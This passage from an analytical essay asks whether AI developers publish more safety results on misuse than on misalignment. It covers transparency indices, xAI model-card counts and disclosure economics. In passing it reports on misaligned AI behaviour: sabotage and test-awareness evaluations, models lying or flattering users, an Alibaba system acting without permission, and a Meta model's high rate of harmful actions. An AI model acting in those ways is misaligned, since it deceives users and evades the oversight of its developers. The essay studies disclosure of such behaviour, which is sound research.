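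Neither government's published findings cover whether Kimi K3 deceives its users or resists correction. Anzen Research pointed out this gap in August, when it published an independent audit of the model's alignment, honesty, evaluation awareness and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. It released its logs and settings so that others could repeat the work. It also warned that some of its refusal figures partly reflect the hosting company's filters, which don't apply when someone runs the weights privately.

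### Testing by outsiders

Open-weight developers can reasonably defend publishing few safety results by pointing out that anyone can test their models. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented processors without relying on DeepSeek's servers, which outsiders can't do with Grok or Gemini. Outsiders can also remove an open model's safeguards and measure how it behaves without them.

Outside testers usually start after the release, when a bad result can no longer prevent it. They don't see earlier versions of the model or know what went wrong in training, which is where Anthropic found some of its most worrying behaviour in Claude Opus 4. They may also lack the means to test a model fully. Even the British and American institutes ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and they based their overall estimate of its abilities on ExploitBench alone.

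The official tests also leave out misalignment. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, CAISI reported scores on hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and measured how closely the answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's line. Together with its work on DeepSeek and Kimi K3, that makes four evaluations with results on capabilities, security or propaganda and none on sabotage or hidden goals. (Propaganda is a borderline case. It may work against users, but it isn't misalignment with a developer that intended it.)

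CAISI concentrates on misuse because it was instructed to look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence. A desire to avoid blame can't explain this focus, since CAISI has no product to protect. The 2023 White House list may have shaped companies' tests in the same way that CAISI's instructions shaped its own.

### Alibaba and Mistral

Alibaba has not published a safety framework, but it is the only one of the four companies that outside experts have praised for openness about misalignment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited it with "more transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity than its peers". They also noted an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission, and thought the company addressed it properly.

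The praise is modest, since it may compare Alibaba only with other Chinese developers, and the same reviewers gave the company an F for risk assessment. Even so, Alibaba's disclosure doesn't fit the misuse-emphasis hypothesis.

The reviewers found almost nothing to assess at Mistral. They wrote that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. If the leaders mean what they say, their disbelief in these risks explains the missing framework better than a strategy of blaming users does. The institute also reported that Mistral disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy its military systems. That puts the responsibility on the user, but it concerns weapons contracts and has no clear connection to what Mistral publishes about its models.

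### The AI Safety Index

These judgements come from the AI Safety Index, published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies, and the institute averaged the grades.

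The table gives overall scores for the companies covered here, on a scale where 4 is an A, 2 is a C and 0 is an F. The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute did not grade Moonshot in July.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Risk assessment, July | Safety framework, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
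| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F |

The grades for risk assessment are the most relevant, because they concern tests that the companies ran on their flagship models. The reviewers found "little to no substance to assess" at the companies below xAI in that area. This supports the conclusion that DeepSeek and Mistral generally disclose little or nothing, and mostly supports it for Alibaba. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, too early to cover Kimi K3 or Alibaba's latest model.

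The index can't show whether a company discloses more about one kind of risk than another, because the institute published only one grade for each area, and every area mixes several subjects. Some individual indicators also mix subjects. One on dangerous capabilities covers hacking, influence operations and a model's ability to copy itself, and another pools several benchmarks, including resistance to misuse and honesty under pressure. Other indicators cover only misuse, such as human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm, or only misalignment, such as monitoring for misaligned models inside the company.

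xAI's fall illustrates the problem. The company published its sabotage audit of Grok 4.20 eight weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence, yet its score dropped by almost half. The reviewers cited other failings, including the lack of tests on automating AI research and the use of Grok to make sexual images of people, including minors. Those are legitimate reasons for a low grade, but someone using the score to track xAI's openness about misalignment would conclude that it had declined that spring, when it had improved.

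The reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades, and they don't show that developers consistently prefer to discuss misuse over misalignment. The reviewers praised Anthropic's tests for scheming. They thought Meta's framework was inadequate on chemical and biological risks, which had been two of its main subjects when the company ignored loss of control. They also found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model the index assessed, which would be surprising if developers wanted above all to talk about misuse.

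The index has other weaknesses. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a grade changed because of the company or the panel. The institute also added two indicators and a reviewer between the editions. The index lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a company could be fully open about its tests and still lose credit on both.

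### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures disclosure more directly. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though some of the drop may be because the researchers replaced many indicators and made others stricter.

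IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI tied for last with the image company Midjourney at 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Mistral's score fell by 37 points from 2024, a drop of more than two-thirds, and Meta's fell by 29 points, or about half. The researchers did not score Moonshot.

Open weights turned out to be a poor guide to open disclosure. The five open-weight developers scored better on average than the eight others, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. (Mistral counted as a closed developer here, because the researchers assessed its Medium 3 model.)

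In their transparency index, Wan and colleagues placed DeepSeek in the same middle group as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade in its own index. Both results make sense because a company can earn many transparency points by describing its architecture and data, without disclosing whether it tested the model for deception. Of the 100 transparency indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model.

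The scores are also old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Grok 3 among the models assessed, so xAI's 14 points don't cover the Grok 4 card or anything after it. The scores also reflect how much effort companies made. Companies that wrote their own submissions scored considerably higher, and the research team had to write them for xAI, Anthropic and all three of the developers it scored from this group. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.

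### Comparisons by type of risk

In 2023 and 2024, the transparency index came closer to separating misuse from misalignment. The researchers checked whether companies had evaluated both malicious risks, such as disinformation, and unintentional ones, such as bias. Malicious risks are roughly misuse, but a company could meet the requirement for unintentional risks by testing for stereotypes, without ever checking for misalignment such as lying or evading oversight. The 2025 total doesn't separate misuse from misalignment either, because it adds risk disclosures to everything else the index scores.

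SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators the Future of Life Institute borrows, rates safety frameworks by how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Those categories alone wouldn't show that a company did well at each step for biological weapons but badly for loss of control, which could happen. Stein-Perlman runs two sites that examine companies' safety work and the claims they base on their tests, but he last updated both in September 2025, before Meta and xAI published their wider misalignment results.

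The AI Model Risk Catalog sorts the risks in model cards by type, but it pools many developers and counts the risks they name rather than the tests they ran. A card that mentions deception in one sentence could count the same as a card with 20 pages of results on deception.

To test the misuse-emphasis hypothesis, researchers would need to score each document separately for misuse and misalignment, recording in each case whether the company ran a test, published a figure and explained what result would have stopped the release. They would need to repeat this for each company's successive models. The scores would still measure only what companies disclose, so a developer that had found nothing alarming could receive the same score as one that had hidden an alarming result.

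## Which explanation fits each company

xAI prints most of its safety results in tables, so a rough version of that scoring is possible for three of its cards: Grok 4 (August 2025), Grok 4.20 (April 2026) and Grok 4.6 (August 2026).

### Counting results in three xAI cards

In this count, each line of a results table counts once, even if xAI tested two versions of the model. For Grok 4.6, only lines in the safety sections count. A line is classed as measuring the model's own behaviour if it measures a tendency such as lying or agreeing with a user's mistake, but not if it measures a dangerous skill or whether the model goes along with a harmful request.

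By that rule, 3 of the 15 results that xAI reported for Grok 4 are about the model's own behaviour: lying, political bias and sycophancy. For Grok 4.20, 8 of 25 are: one on lying, three on sycophancy, two on sabotage, one on overconfidence and one on test awareness. For Grok 4.6, 2 of 25 are, on lying and sycophancy.

Some lines could be classified either way. Political bias counts as misalignment because the slant comes from the model, and overconfidence counts because a model that overstates its certainty misleads people without being asked to. Self-harm doesn't count because the test begins with a person in crisis or asking for help with self-harm, although the model also fails if it refuses without directing them to support. Hacking skill doesn't count, although xAI wrote that a rogue model would need it. The table shows how the shares would change under a different rule.

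| Rule | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | 3 of 15 (20%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Without political bias and overconfidence | 2 of 15 (13%) | 7 of 25 (28%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| With self-harm | 3 of 15 (20%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| With hacking skill | 5 of 15 (33%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| With the audit's tests of cooperation with misuse | 3 of 15 (20%) | 11 of 25 (44%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
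| Only lying, sabotage and test awareness | 1 of 15 (7%) | 4 of 25 (16%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

Grok 4.20 has the largest share and Grok 4.6 the smallest under every rule in the table. The gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.6 depends more on what is counted. Leaving out political bias and adding self-harm at the same time puts Grok 4 at 13% and Grok 4.6 at 12%. Grok 4.6 would move ahead of Grok 4 if its hallucination rate, which xAI listed with its search results, also counted.

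The shares are crude. For example, xAI gave three lines to WMDP, a single multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, because it reported biology, chemistry and hacking separately. Nobody knows what the right share would be, so the change from one card to the next is more informative than any single figure. The rule would also be unfair to Google because it wouldn't count the company's stealth and situational-awareness tests, which measure skills but which Google ran to assess misalignment.

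The share devoted to misalignment can't be calculated for a company with no report, because it would be 0 out of 0. This was the case for xAI during the 42 days after it launched Grok 4, and for OpenAI with GPT-4.1. It was also the case for Meta with Llama 4, whose model card contains no safety figures. Recording these cases as 0% would make the three companies look like the strongest examples of discussing only misuse, when they had published no safety figures.

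### Why buyers should treat silence as bad news

Economists have studied why a seller would publish bad news about its product. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold between 0 and 100. The seller can leave a box unlabelled or write "at least" some number on it, but can't lie, and buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. A buyer who reads "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. So any seller with apples in the box does best by stating the true number.

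Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can hide any of them but can't falsify them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will only make a report that leaves the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. But a buyer who understands this strategy won't be too optimistic on average, and since the estimate is never too low, it can never be too high either. The salesman therefore can't gain by hiding data.

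The theory implies that readers of safety reports should treat a missing deception result as the worst possible one, and that developers, expecting this, should publish their results. Developers often don't, so some of the theory's conditions must not hold for AI.

One condition is that buyers agree on what counts as bad. Grossman assumed that all buyers are alike, but people disagree about whether a model should act against an operator who is flooding a village, so they can't agree on which sabotage score is worst. Buyers must also care about the score. Milgrom noted that his game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman reports nothing useful. He set it aside as unreasonable, but it may be a fair description of customers who choose a model for its price and coding scores.

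Grossman also considered products whose quality a seller can't easily prove. He argued that a warranty can then replace disclosure, and that buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. His argument requires that the chance of a breakdown depend only on the product's quality. When users can retrain a model, as they can with Meta's Llama 4, that chance also depends on what users do, so even a developer with a very safe model would have good reason to refuse a warranty. The Llama 4 licence disclaims all liability, but this is less damning than Grossman's argument would suggest.

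### When a developer can safely say nothing

The theory also requires buyers to know that the seller has the information. Milgrom noted that his result depends on this and suggested studying a salesman whose holdings buyers can't verify. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) cite his paper as an example of models in which a firm may or may not have private information.

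To illustrate the effect of this uncertainty, suppose that twelve developers each release a model, and that a fully informed reader would rate each model's alignment at 30, 60 or 90, with each rating equally likely. Six developers ran misalignment tests: two got 30, two got 60 and two got 90. The other six ran none, so their models would rate 60 on average. Readers know that half of the developers ran tests, but not which half.

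The developers with results of 90 and 60 publish them. The two with results of 30 stay silent, alongside the six that have nothing to publish. A reader who sees a silent developer should therefore rate its model at:

(6 × 60 + 2 × 30) ÷ 8 = 52.5

A developer with a result of 30 gains 22.5 points by staying silent, while one with a result of 60 would lose points by staying silent, so neither wants to change what it is doing. Only one in four silent developers is hiding anything.

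If nine of the twelve had run tests and three had gotten each result, a silent developer's rating would fall to 45, and half of the silent developers would be hiding a bad result. If all twelve had run tests and readers knew it, the rating would fall to 30, and silence would no longer help anyone.

Developers also choose whether to run the tests. With six of the twelve testing, a developer that tests can expect an average rating of 67.5, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. A developer that doesn't test gets 52.5. It will therefore test only if the 15-point gain outweighs the burden of testing. Legal risk adds to that burden, since California's law treats a reassuring statement more harshly if the company has strong evidence against it, which a developer that never tests won't have.

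*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises two results by the accounting researcher Verrecchia. The first, from 1983, is that when disclosure costs a firm more, its news must be better before it will publish. In the example, if publishing takes away 35 points, a developer with a result of 60 keeps only 25, so it does better by staying silent, even if readers assume the worst and rate it at 30. The second, later result is that firms publish more readily when their information is precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more.

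### What the theory implies for misalignment results

These disclosure models predict more silence about misalignment than about misuse, even from a developer with no particular wish to blame users. The 2023 White House commitments listed weapons and hacking among the subjects of testing, so readers expect signatories to have those results. The list omitted deception, so a company that published nothing on it might not have tested for it. Misalignment tests are also less precise, partly because AI models recognise them, and Verrecchia's later result implies that companies lose less by withholding imprecise scores.

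Grok 4 fits this account well. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's adviser, said that the company had run dangerous capability evaluations, so readers who believed him knew that xAI was withholding results on misuse. He didn't mention tests of the model's tendencies, so outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI was also withholding results on misalignment or had none. Kevin Bankston had been similarly unsure about Google in April.

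Later events can sometimes show whether a company was withholding information. According to a summary of *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Kwon, 1988), investors can infer that managers were withholding information if bad news emerges independently and the managers then reveal that things aren't as bad as feared. Outsiders published damaging tests of Grok 4 within days of its launch, but xAI didn't publish its model card until 20 August. It could easily have run its tests in that time, so the card doesn't show that xAI was withholding results at launch.

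The Grok 4.6 card's omission of sabotage is harder to excuse because the audit xAI published in April showed that the company had a tool for measuring it. xAI may not have used the tool on the new model, but the audit makes it much more likely that the company had sabotage results for that model.

Milgrom's theory also covers readers with little time. If a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. An abstract is such a report. In the Muse Spark abstract, Meta left out the model's high rate of harmful actions, as the theory predicts. But Meta also named jailbreaks and prompt injection as weaknesses, which a company choosing only favourable facts would have left out too. The misuse-emphasis hypothesis explains this choice better than the general theory does.

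### What each explanation predicts

At least six explanations could account for why a company reports little about misalignment. More than one can fit the same company, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What the company's reports should look like |
|---|---|
| Avoiding blame for its own product | Detailed on misuse; bad results on the model's own behaviour missing or played down |
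| Haste | Late, thin on every risk and full of errors, with the missing results following later |
| Too few safety staff | Mostly borrowed tests, with the biggest gaps where a company would have to build its own; better after hiring |
| Immature misalignment tests | Few results at first and many caveats, then more results as tests improve |
| Legal exposure | Close to the legal minimum, with fewer voluntary admissions and numerical limits |
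| Sincere doubt about loss of control | An open decision to leave the risk out, with reasons, and little private testing of it |

The evidence of motive is weak. No company said it left anything out to avoid blame, but a company with that motive would be unlikely to admit it. Public statements by staff and executives are useful mainly when they commit the company to a reason that can be checked against its documents.

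### Google and OpenAI

Haste explains most of Google's conduct with Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the company was late with results on every severe risk. Google ran its deceptive-alignment tests on a March version of the model and published the scores in the spring, so immature tests can't be the reason for the delay. But haste doesn't explain why Google took five months to say whether the British government had tested the model. It seems more likely that Google was reluctant to admit that the government's institute had received the model only after its release.

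OpenAI did not report on GPT-4.1 because of its rule about frontier models, not because it was in a hurry. This fits the theory of costly disclosure, in which a company skips the work of reporting if it doesn't expect readers to punish it for a missing report.

OpenAI has pointed to misuse in one lawsuit against it and to misalignment in another. It seems to choose whichever description suits the facts of the case. This supports the idea that the company cares about blame, but not that it always prefers to talk about misuse.

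### Meta

Sincere doubt about the risk explains Meta's 2025 framework better than any other explanation. Meta openly left out risks it considered "theoretical" and gave criteria for doing so. If it had believed loss of control was a real risk and wanted to hide that, it would more likely have included a vague paragraph, which would have taken little effort and deflected the criticism that followed.

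A company has an interest in believing that its product can't turn against people, and its executives may sincerely hold that view more firmly than the evidence justifies. Documents can't show whether they believe it or are pretending, and the effect on readers of the framework was the same either way.

Meta's long report on Muse Spark followed new hiring and the publication of new tests, which fits the explanations based on staffing and immature tests. Meta published far more bad news after California's law took effect than before, the opposite of what the legal exposure explanation predicts. Avoiding blame is a better explanation only for what the report's abstract emphasizes.

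### xAI

No single explanation fits xAI. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no report on any risk, which looks more like haste or indifference than an effort to direct attention.

The August 2025 card shows signs of a small team's work. Eleven of its 15 results come from tests that xAI took from published research, including a persuasion game from OpenAI and a sycophancy test from Anthropic. xAI also wrote that earlier versions of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes and were easy to hijack. A company that emphasized misuse to shift blame would avoid presenting it as a fault in its own product, as xAI did here.

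The Grok 4.20 card gives some support to the explanation that the tests are immature. xAI left out the multi-agent version's lying rate on the MASK test because MASK requires instructions that interfere with those each agent receives. It also wrote that it was still refining its alignment audit. But xAI also left out that version's results on two misuse tests, AgentHarm and AgentDojo.

Neither explanation works for Grok 4.6. Tests that xAI could run in April were no less mature in August, and xAI had enough staff to create three benchmarks just for AI development work. Haste may have played a part, since within five days the company had to correct results on hacking, self-harm, lying and legal work. xAI still mentions "neutrality" in its introduction to the two remaining behaviour tests, although neither measures it. The company may have kept the wording from an earlier card after dropping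 the test of political bias.

Legal exposure explains more of the Grok 4.6 card, because xAI presented its biology and chemistry tests as checks against capability thresholds of the kind that California's law requires. But xAI also kept tests of self-harm and child safety, which have little to do with the law's definition of catastrophic risk and which a company retreating to the legal minimum could have dropped first. Avoiding blame is harder to rule out for this release than for xAI's others, though the April results that xAI stopped updating had mostly been improving.

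The records of open-weight developers need less explanation. DeepSeek's V4 report covers safety too briefly to favour one risk over the other, and sincere doubt best explains Mistral's record.

### Whether a misuse-heavy card reflects a sincere ranking

A company might publish more on misuse because it considers misuse more dangerous. xAI gave a reason of this kind in the Grok 4 card, writing that it puts bioweapons first because they have "the potential for the greatest scale of harm" and because AI makes them easier to develop. If xAI believes this, a card full of biology results honestly reflects its priorities. Many people outside the industry would agree with that ranking.

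Given this objection, a low share of misalignment results is not enough to show that a company wants to hide them. But the objection explains xAI's record over time less well. xAI repeated the ranking in nearly the same words in April 2026, yet its share of own-behaviour results had risen from 20% to 32%. Four months later the share was 8%. A stable belief about which risk is worst can explain why a company always reports more on misuse, but it can't explain such large changes in the share.

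The ranking also does not compare bioweapons with loss of control. xAI stated it in passages about the knowledge and skills that might help an attacker. A system that people can no longer correct could do at least as much harm as a bioweapon, so to rank bioweapons higher, xAI would need to argue that loss of control is much less likely. xAI has called loss-of-control scenarios speculative, but it has not published an estimate of their likelihood.

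### Every developer, most developers or some

The misuse-emphasis hypothesis can mean that all, most, or some developers stress misuse over misalignment. The same evidence affects these claims very differently.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 is a counterexample to the claim about every developer, and one is enough to refute it. Further counterexamples, such as Meta's report on Muse Spark, make it harder to object that Anthropic is unusual.

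A single counterexample can't refute the claim that most developers stress misuse, because the claim is about a proportion. To test it, a researcher has to decide which developers to include. Of the nine companies whose records matter most here, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot have published so little about safety that there is almost nothing to classify. Counting them as companies that don't stress misuse makes the claim look weaker than it should, and leaving them out makes the result depend on a handful of American companies and Alibaba. The result also depends on whether the researcher counts companies or releases. For example, Meta's 2025 framework supports the claim, but much of its 2026 report contradicts it.

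Meta's 2025 framework is enough to show that some developers stress misuse. It doesn't establish the motive, because sincere doubt explains the framework at least as well. Proving the motive for even one company would probably require internal records of a decision about what to publish. A lawsuit could make such records public, and California's suit against OpenAI, which accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, might be the first to do so.
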